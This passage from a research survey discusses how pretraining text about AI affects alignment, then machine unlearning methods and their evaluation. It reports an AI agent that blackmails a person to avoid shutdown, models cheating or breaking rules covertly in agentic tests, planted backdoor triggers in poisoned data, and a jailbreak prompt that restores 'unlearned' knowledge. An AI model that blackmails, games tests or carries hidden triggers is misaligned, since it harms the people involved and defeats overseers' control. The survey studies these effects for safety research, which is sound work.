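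The evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models misaligned is weaker. The unfiltered model scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was also the most likely of the four models to pick an option by its position, which pulls the score towards 50% when the options appear in both orders. Some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore come from how consistently they read the question. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as manipulativeness, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered more randomly.

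### Post-training and late additions

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, using open data from Olmo 3. They fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations and then on about 260,000 preference pairs, with no reinforcement learning. They also trained versions with the synthetic documents included only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. These versions were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the models that had them throughout.

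The next table covers the questions with matching documents. Before each conversation, the post-trained models were given a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 34% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | At the very end | 1% | 9% |
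| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | At the very end | 74% | 43% |

The late additions provide the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. They raised the rate of misaligned choices well above the 50% expected from guessing, including on the textbook questions, where the base models made misaligned choices 60% and 68% of the time. Post-training reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

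Adding aligned documents only in midtraining gave the post-trained model 20 of the 24 points of improvement it got from having them throughout training. Without the system prompt, adding them only in midtraining gave about half of the improvement. Adding them only at the very end worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with or without the system prompt. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by training an existing base model further, without pretraining a new one. Average scores on seven standard tests fell slightly, from 49% to 45% when the documents were added throughout and to 47% when they were added late.

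The strangest result was that the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the baseline, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as Li and colleagues argued for toxic text. But models that met such documents late ended up worse than the baseline, so exposure alone does not help. The 21% result could also be peculiar to one training run, since the team could afford only one per condition. The team has no explanation for why this model's share of misaligned choices fell sharply in the first part of midtraining, when it was still training on misaligned documents.

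### Whether starting early matters

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce a different kind of safety text, the rewritten web pages and refusals described earlier. With ordinary sampling, their base models were safest when this text started partway through the 600 billion training tokens.

The same was true after instruction tuning. When Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the harmless GSM8K problems, the one that had started after 20% of the tokens did best. But with the search procedure based on warning tags, starting at the beginning was best both before and after this fine-tuning. Starting early also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text, and did not appear to reduce general ability.

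Sam and colleagues speculate that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language, but that the warning tag works better the longer the model has practised with it. Their experiment cannot settle this, because a model that starts later also sees less safety text. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety text, so amount alone is unlikely to explain the results. Amount could still be part of the explanation if some safety text helps and too much does harm. Tice and colleagues' comparison also fails to separate timing from amount.

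In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 pretraining data. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a written list of values called a constitution. They varied the timing of the comments but not the amount, training one model on them throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end. Both models then had the same post-training.

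With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the early model followed the constitution better than the late model. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model trained without comments. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. Late comments were enough to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

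These results seem to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with documents added late in training, but the tests and texts differ. Tice and colleagues asked about situations close to those in their documents. Late training may be enough for such questions but less useful for unfamiliar dilemmas. Their documents were also usually written in the third person, and in a smaller trial, Minder and colleagues found that third-person comments barely improved adherence to the constitution.

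The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers resembled the comments in style and values. Minder and colleagues think that post-training then attaches the assistant to a character the model has already learned. In one check, they removed every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model trained without the comments never cited it. Later training on chemistry text weakened the values of all the models, though the early ones kept their advantage. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples largely prevented this.

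### What the dilemmas measure

Tice and colleagues' most impressive figure, the fall from 45% to 9%, comes from questions for which the model had read thousands of documents describing the right choice, which is close to training on the answers. They reply that the rate fell similarly on the textbook questions, which had no such documents. This rules out simple memorisation of particular answers. But one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both cover subjects such as deception and power-seeking. The documents may have taught the narrow rule that an AI in a story about AI safety picks the honest option that leaves people in control.

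Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. In midtraining, they added ordinary fiction in which an AI behaves well, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well than documents based on the test scenarios. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to the test "may be the primary driver" of the difference, though they also note that most of a novel is about other characters and scenery.

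A second objection is that the model only picks option A or B and never has to lie to anyone or copy itself to another computer. Tice and colleagues accept this and say they measure propensities, because models of this size cannot carry out long tasks with tools. To check that the questions measure something real, they tested GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. GPT-5.2 can clearly tell the options apart, but it can also produce either result on request, so a low rate of misaligned answers may mean only that a model recognises the expected answer.

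For a base model, the alignment prior is a tendency to imitate a character rather than a disposition of the model's own. Imitation can still do harm, for example if an assistant deletes an email because AIs in stories do so. The important question is how firmly the model keeps to the character, and the evidence is mixed. The differences between Tice and colleagues' models survived further training on 728 million tokens of quiz questions and Python code, but they offered no protection against training on bad advice. After fine-tuning on examples of dangerous medical advice, risky investment tips or reckless sports recommendations, all four main models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

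The benefit might also be smaller in a stronger model than this baseline suggests. OLMo 2 7B, which Ai2 released before these documents existed, chose the misaligned answer 8% of the time on the same questions with the same system prompt, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. A better general training recipe can evidently reach a similar score without these documents.

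### Larger models and tests of actions

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and left a third unchanged. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

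On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, training on either kind of document tended to make the model better aligned than training on neither, and on most tests the kind of document made little difference. OpenAI suggests the documents may work by making the whole subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. In agentic tests, where the model acts through tools and has chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three models had about the same average score.

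Anthropic obtained better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. In their test, an AI agent learns that it faces shutdown and finds compromising information about the person responsible. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks targeting harmlessness.

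Anthropic may have succeeded where OpenAI did not because its documents explained the values and reasoning behind good behaviour, because its reinforcement learning encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, or both. Outsiders cannot tell how much each difference mattered, because neither company has published its full training data.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that pretraining has a minor influence on how a model behaves and that post-training matters much more. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. Kutasov and colleagues' work partly supports this view. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas cut misaligned actions from 22% to about 1% on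 average across three agentic tests. But the same team also attributes Claude 4's blackmail to its alignment prior, meaning what it had learned about AI in pretraining. They argue that the model fell back on this prior in unfamiliar agentic situations because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

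If that account is right, the alignment prior matters most where post-training leaves a choice open. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created such a case with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a shipping office where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter's rules or by lowest cost. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, mixed with Olmo 3 midtraining data. They then instruction-tuned it on Dolci and fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice.

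When the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The fine-tuning examples had not shown which to follow, so this preference came from the documents. After the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another version, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. With a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Baines and colleagues used a single training run for most conditions and caution that companies may have better methods.

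The 2% of conflicting examples changed what the model did much more than what it said about the charter. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the version trained without those examples, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

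## Unlearning: what it means to remove data from a trained model

Filtering has to happen before training. If a developer discovers afterwards that a model trained on private letters, a pirated novel or instructions for a weapon, the reliable remedy is to retrain it without that text, but doing this for a large model after every discovery would be far too expensive. Machine unlearning tries to get the same result by changing the finished model. Researchers also use it as a cheaper substitute for retraining in experiments, as the Georgia Tech team did when it had Olmo 3 unlearn literary documents. Both uses assume that the procedure undoes the effect of the data, but many procedures called unlearning only keep that effect out of the model's answers.

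### The retrained reference model

Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part of D whose influence should be removed. The rest of D is the retain set, R. The retrained reference model is a model trained from scratch on R alone. An unlearning procedure modifies the model trained on D, and it succeeds to the extent that the result matches the reference model.

Training involves chance, so training on R could produce many slightly different models, some more probable than others. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if it produces the same models with the same probabilities. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance τ:

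distance(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

Researchers can measure this distance between the weights or between the answers to some set of prompts. One common version, borrowed from privacy research, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[unlearned in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained in S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

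Exact unlearning is practical if the developer plans for it before training. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the models whose part contained the data. This doesn't work for a single large model trained on all the data, so most work on language models studies approximate unlearning.

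The reference model for judging unlearning may be too expensive to train, but Yoon and colleagues argue that the expense does not change what a claim of unlearning means. They accept a substitute, such as the last checkpoint from before the model trained on F, if researchers state openly that they used one. Identifying that checkpoint requires published checkpoints and a record of the data order.

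### Data, capabilities and hidden knowledge

Much of the research aims instead to remove a capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the hazardous-knowledge exam described earlier, set out to lower a model's score on the exam while keeping its general ability. The forget set of scientific papers is only a sample of the subject, so the method has to generalise from it. Removing only the influence of those papers might leave the capability in place, because a model retrained without them could still learn the same material from other pages in the corpus and pass the exam.

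Removing data can also require removing a capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, which makes the company's model better at mathematics in general. If the reference model lacks that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too, including on problems outside the forget set. A model that only refuses to answer the original problems has not unlearned them. Unlearning poisoned data, which attackers plant to give a model a hidden bad behaviour, likewise requires removing that behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods often failed to do this when the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples.

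Deletion means removing the influence of the forget set from the weights. Suppression means keeping knowledge out of the model's answers while it remains recoverable from the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a precise criterion for deleting single facts. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer: I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, U is the unlearning procedure, θ is the trained weights and Y is the answer.

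Suppression is often enough for an online service, but it gives much weaker protection once people can download the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between suppression and deletion, where the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. It describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge.

### A fact that the retained text also implies

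Under the definition, a model can unlearn the forget set and still produce a fact from it if the retained text also supports that fact. Suppose an engineer asks a developer to remove a newspaper profile that gives her birthplace as Graz. The retained text includes an interview in which she mentions her twin brother, and his obituary, which says he was born in Graz. Neither page states where she was born, but a model could infer it from the two.

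If the retrained reference model answers "Graz" 40% of the time, an unlearned model passes the test by doing the same, even though the engineer may feel that nothing has changed. A model that never answers "Graz" does not match the reference, so something other than deletion has affected its answers. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that a model should be able to answer from data it is still allowed to use, and that never revealing the birthplace is a separate goal with its own tests. To pursue that goal, the developer could add the interview and the obituary to the forget set, or train the model to decline the question.

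*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one fact from a chain often leaves the others in place. Whether that counts as failure depends on what the retained training text supports, and researchers can check this only if they have the corpus. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by applying their criterion only to facts that nobody could practically guess from the retained text.

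### Four methods and their objectives

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Let L(F) be the average loss on the forget set and L(R) the average loss on the retain set. The method then minimises

−L(F)

But this quantity has no lower limit, because the probability of the text can always fall further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model briefly moved closer to the reference and then collapsed into gibberish. They attribute the collapse to corrections that do not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the text.

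Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

−L(F) + α · L(R)

The number α sets how strongly the method protects the retained text. With α at zero, the method is gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts preference tuning by keeping only the rejected answers. Let p be the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

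(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive setting. This quantity cannot fall below zero. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each correction by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start. If β is 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less probable, the multiplier is about 0.02, so NPO almost stops pushing. In a simple classification problem, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent carries the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO does so only in proportion to the logarithm. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

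Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations. Let h be the activations at a chosen layer and h₀ those of the original model on the same text. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU picks a random direction u and a size c, and pushes the activations for forget-set text towards the point c·u, while holding those for retained text where they were:

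average over F of ‖h − c·u‖² + α · average over R of ‖h − h₀‖²

The later layers then receive noise when the model processes text about the forbidden subject. This objective doesn't use the retrained reference model, and a model never trained on the subject would not be expected to produce such noise. NPO doesn't use the reference model either, though by stopping early it may produce a model closer to the reference.

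### Why a low score is not enough

Researchers most often measure accuracy on questions about the forgotten material and general ability on a benchmark such as MMLU. They need both because a model that has lost its general ability also fails the questions. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent brought accuracy on WMDP questions close to chance but also substantially lowered MMLU scores.

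Researchers measure how much a model's written answer overlaps with the correct one, usually with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues divide the length of this sequence by the length of the correct answer. Membership inference, described earlier, tests whether the forgotten text still has the raised probability typical of training text.

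A low score on questions about the data to be forgotten can come from deletion, suppression, a trained refusal or general damage. A score can also be too low. The reference model may get some answers right by guessing or from retained text, so a model that scores below it has changed in some way that leaving out the data would not have caused. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds that stock refusals and passages to which the model assigns extremely low probability can reveal to an outsider what the developer removed.

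Several studies show that a model can score low after unlearning because its knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, to remove its knowledge of people, landmarks and other real things. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a picture fell from 89% to 2%. When the question named the thing in words, accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, because RMU had broken the link between the picture and the knowledge without removing the knowledge itself.

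Other interventions bring answers back without any training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and recovered much of the missing knowledge by emphasising keywords in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined a published Llama 2 model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. Its overlap score had fallen from 0.97 to 0.57, and rose to 0.78 when the prompt told it to act as an absolutely obedient agent. This last result is weaker than it looks because the team used only 35 questions, all chosen because the original and unlearned models answered them differently, so almost any change of prompt might restore some answers.

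Examining a model's activations does not establish whether knowledge has been removed either. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained simple classifiers on the activations of models unlearned with an early method, found that they did little better than guessing, and took this as a sign that the method had done more than superficially hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers also fail on models unlearned with RMU, even though people have jailbroken those models. The classifiers can detect only what is in the activations, and the weights may contain knowledge that does not appear there.

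A better measure compares the unlearned model with the reference. TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, calculates how probable the right answer is relative to wrong ones under each model, then tests whether the two sets of ratios differ statistically. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed this test while keeping most of the model's general ability. A model that passes shows no clear difference from the reference on those questions, but it could still contain suppressed knowledge.

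### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger designed a test for hidden knowledge. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts and split the facts at random into two groups, then train the unlearned model on one group and test it on the other. Because the facts are unrelated, the training cannot teach the tested ones. But if unlearning hid all the facts in a similar way, training on some of them may undo the hiding for the rest.

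They first checked that the test could detect suppression where they knew it existed. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

To see how to read the results, suppose the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and researchers have a retrained reference model.

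| Model (invented figures) | Accuracy on forgotten facts | After training on other facts from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | Not tested |
| Retrained reference | 27% | 30% |
| Unlearned | 25% | 52% |

The original model scores 60%, while the reference model, trained only on the retained text, scores 27%, which is close to guessing. The forget set therefore supplied nearly all of this knowledge. The unlearned model's score of 25% shows that unlearning changed the answers, but not whether it deleted the knowledge or suppressed it well, since either would bring the score to about the reference model's level. Scoring two points below the reference is not extra success, and with a few hundred questions the difference could easily be chance.

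The right-hand column lets us tell the explanations apart. The reference gains 3 points, perhaps from practice with the question format, while the unlearned model gains 27 from the same training. The new facts cannot explain the other 24 points, because the reference trained on them too, so the unlearned model must have kept information that the reference never had. This does not show that all the knowledge survived. The remaining 8-point gap, between 52% and 60%, may reflect knowledge that unlearning removed or that this training failed to bring back.

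The reference is needed to check whether the training simply taught the model the domain. If the reference had also climbed to 52%, that would have explained the result, and the test would have provided no evidence about unlearning. If both models had ended at 30%, the result would have been evidence of deletion but not proof. Deeb and Roger note that their test might miss a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model. The test also works badly for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches the rest.

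The choice of retraining text also affects whether a model recovers unlearned information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn the names of some TOFU authors, then trained it either on other facts about the same authors or on similarly worded questions asking for different authors' names. The similarly worded questions brought back far more of the forgotten names. After a fixed amount of gradient ascent, training on the other facts recovered no names, while training on the similarly worded questions recovered names within a few steps. A test that used only other facts about the same authors would have wrongly suggested that the names had been deleted.

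Slow relearning does not prove deletion, because relearning speed depends on both how much knowledge is left and how hard the method has made further training. At every model size that Glarou and Jaggi tried, adding reverse training steps to document filtering more than doubled the amount of medical text a model needed to catch up, even though the model with filtering alone had never trained on the removed documents.

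On real models, the test has mostly shown that unlearning suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, with settings that lowered its accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They then trained the unlearned models on 628 facts and tested them on 157 others. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same training.

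Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, unlearned facts about celebrities from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Every method brought accuracy on the forget set to 0%. Training the unlearned models on a tenth of the set raised accuracy on the rest to 68% for gradient ascent but 18% for NPO. Some of this recovery may be better guessing, which nobody outside Meta can check by retraining Llama without these celebrities, though the low figure for NPO suggests that guessing explains little of the 68%. Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each neuron, a single number in the activations, raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. Unlearning had strengthened the neurons that lowered it much more than it had weakened the neurons that raised it.

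### Invented facts are easier to remove

In most benchmarks, researchers fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. TOFU uses fictional authors who appear nowhere else, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers therefore know exactly what is in the forget set, and nothing in the remaining training data implies the answers. Producing a reference model that never saw the forget set also takes little compute, because researchers need only repeat the fine-tuning without the chosen authors. For facts learned in pretraining, they would need the corpus and enough compute to pretrain again.

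This convenience has a drawback. Deeb and Roger also ran their test on invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, and recovery fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same training, so almost nothing was recovered. Recovery stayed high for RMU. They used only one fine-tuned dataset, but the drop from 88% is large.

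*PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) found a similar gap in the side effects for LLaVA 13B, a model that takes images and text as input. Removing fine-tuned facts about people lowered its score on a general test of image understanding by at most about 10%, while removing pretrained facts lowered it by over 90%. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned facts concerned 50 invented people and the pretrained facts 20 real ones. The paper also reports using a lighter form of training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, only for the fine-tuned facts.

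In October 2026, Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison by matching real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. They applied NPO with identical settings to two image-and-text models. The fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model. All the experiments used the lighter form of training, so full training might give different results.

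Chew and colleagues also offer a proof of why fine-tuned and pretrained facts should differ. Fine-tuned facts can always be removed without harming the model's other knowledge, by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained facts have no such earlier model to return to. The proof assumes that every move away from the current weights harms other knowledge by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, so removing enough of a pretrained fact must do some harm. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it states that the model's knowledge is entangled.

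Gradient difference was the best method overall on LLaVA 7B. In their tests on real things, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 4% on pictures of the forgotten things, but also from 72% to 48% on pictures of things the model was supposed to keep.

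## Testing unlearning on models whose training data is known

In most unlearning experiments, researchers do not know how often the model trained on the facts they want to remove, or in what wording. With a fully open model, they can find the exact text in the training data and count the copies, or show that the text was absent until they added it. They can also draw the forget set from real pretraining text. In a few cases, they can train the same model without that text and use it as a true reference for the unlearned model.

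### From a missing answer to missing data

Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn a patient's case report, and the model then fails every question about the patient. The failure shows the data is gone only if several other things are true.

| What has to be true | How known training data helps |
|---|---|
| The model learned the answers from the forget set | It proves exposure, or absence before the text was added, and gives a count of copies |
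| The tests would reveal the knowledge if it were still there | Researchers can try the tests on models that certainly have or lack the knowledge |
| On the forgotten material, the model behaves like one never trained on it | Researchers can train that model |
| On everything else, the model also behaves like that reference | Researchers can pick similar texts that the model saw equally often and should keep |
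| The forget set contains everything that had to go | Researchers can search the corpus for other copies |

Published experiments mostly test one or two of these conditions at a time, and they have broken each of them at least once.

### Whether the answers came from the forget set

Inventing text is the easiest way to be sure where a model learned it. For *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B until both could reproduce 1,387 documents: 393 short stories by the language model Mixtral, 405 biographies of invented people with fake social security numbers, phone numbers and addresses, and 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia pages in the Dolma corpus. An unlearning method must then remove roughly half of each group from the models and keep the rest. A public contest, SemEval-2025 Task 4, used the same data and models. One entry, *Atyaephyra at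 SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), applied NPO while training only a small set of added weights.

Ramakrishna and colleagues used invented stories because other documents repeat the contents of real novels. A model could answer questions about Harry Potter from Wikipedia and social media alone, but a random phone number would not appear in other documents. The people in the real biographies, however, appeared in both OLMo's pretraining data and its fine-tuning data. A model without the fine-tuning could still answer some of the questions, so a score of zero after unlearning would be too low.

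Strictly, proof that a model saw a text in training has to come from the version of the dataset it was trained on. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the biographies from version 1.6 of Dolma, but Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) report in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that OLMo models of the same generation were trained on version 1.7. Both versions very probably contain the same Wikipedia pages.

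Ramakrishna and colleagues ran four methods on the 7B model for ten passes through the data. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a version of gradient ascent that penalises departures from the original model's predictions all reduced scores to zero on both the forget set and the documents the model was supposed to keep. Gradient difference later restored some of the documents to be kept. NPO did less damage, but its scores were moving in the same direction. MMLU scores fell with every method, so the models had stopped answering mostly because their general abilities were damaged.

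Membership inference ranked the methods differently. Before unlearning, it perfectly separated the real biographies in the forget set from similar ones the model had not trained on. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and the penalised version reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance. NPO best preserved the model but left the forget set easiest to detect, with an AUC that was still high after ten passes.

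Researchers can also use open data to verify that an unlearning target was absent from pretraining. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, chose OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 2.8B partly because the public corpora let them do this, though their main text does not describe how they searched the corpora. They planted one target by fine-tuning the models on 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 poisoned ones, in which the word "Howdy!" precedes the instruction and science fiction replaces the answer. If that pattern was absent from pretraining, fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions alone would produce an accurate reference model with little compute.

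### How often the model saw a fact

Counting copies of a fact matters because repetition makes the fact harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues showed this first with invented people. They trained four models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on 10,000 biographies. One group's biographies were repeated ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They then used question-and-answer pairs to make the models unlearn facts about either the frequent or the rare group.

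In the smallest model, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on questions about people's employers to under 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to complete, it retained about 20 points more accuracy for the frequent group. The gap between the two tests widened in larger models, which lost the answers to questions but retained more of the biographies. Training the model to reply "I don't know" suppressed its answers without removing the knowledge, since biography completion stayed at 98% or higher.

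To test unlearning of real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo 7B. They took pairs such as a country and its capital, or a book and its author, and counted how often both names occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. They then had the model unlearn 100 facts from either the most frequent third or the least frequent third. The typical count was at least 100 times higher in the most frequent group than in the least frequent.

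For the same loss of general ability, OLMo kept more of the frequent facts. When it stopped giving the right answer about a frequent fact, it still recognised that answer in a true-or-false question, with performance no lower than 99%. Performance on the rare facts declined on both tests.

Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. Paris appears in many sentences that do not call it a capital, and these may indirectly support the fact that it is one. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem because the researchers chose which biographies to repeat. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that frequency itself matters. A benchmark built on facts that are rare in the training data will therefore make unlearning look easier than it is for well-known facts.

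### Whether the tests would reveal what remains

Krishnan and colleagues found two tests that disagreed about the same model. To find out which tests are reliable, researchers need models whose knowledge they already know. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 450 such models and tried 12 measures on them. The models are versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the facts are about the invented authors from TOFU, so Llama's undisclosed pretraining data does not matter here.

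Dorna and colleagues began with 30 models trained on a set of facts and 30 trained on similar text without them. They varied the form of the facts, for example by writing them as biographies or paraphrases instead of questions and answers. A faithful measure gives higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. They report how well a measure's scores separate the two groups as an AUC.

They then took about 400 unlearned models and kept, for each measure, those that the measure said had forgotten the facts and that had lost no more than 20% of their general ability. They disturbed these models in two ways. One was to store the weights at lower precision, which adds no information, so a measure should not suddenly find the facts again. The other was to train on the forgotten facts and compare how fast they came back:

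stability = (rise in the reference model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), with a maximum of 1

A value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as the score of a model that had never seen the facts. In that case, the unlearned model had passed the measure while still having some of the knowledge. The table gives results for five of the measures.

| Measure | Separates models with and without the facts | Stability at lower precision | Stability after relearning |
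|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which performed best overall, measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, best separated the two groups of models, but it often passed unlearned models that then relearned quickly. Word overlap, one of the most common measures, was worse than most at separating the groups and no better after relearning.

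The stability figures depend on the unlearning methods as well as the measure. If every method only suppresses the facts, no measure of the model's answers will do well after relearning. Dorna and colleagues also tested only facts from fine-tuning, which are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. A measure that fails on these facts is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that does well may still miss knowledge that a model learned from trillions of tokens.

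The collection also shows what happens when researchers reward forgetting without limit. On a combined scale where higher means less knowledge, gradient difference scored 0.97, the highest of eight methods. The reference model scored only 0.31, because a model can get partway to the right answers by guessing and by knowing the format. Gradient difference also had the lowest privacy score, because it no longer behaved like a model that had never seen the data. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored 0.32 for forgetting, and Dorna and colleagues ranked it first overall. They warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

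### Hubble: a reference for text seen in pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models in pairs to get a reference model for text seen during pretraining. In each pair, the standard model trained on public web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. The main set has eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. The whole project took about 200,000 GPU-hours, and the team published the data, code and checkpoints.

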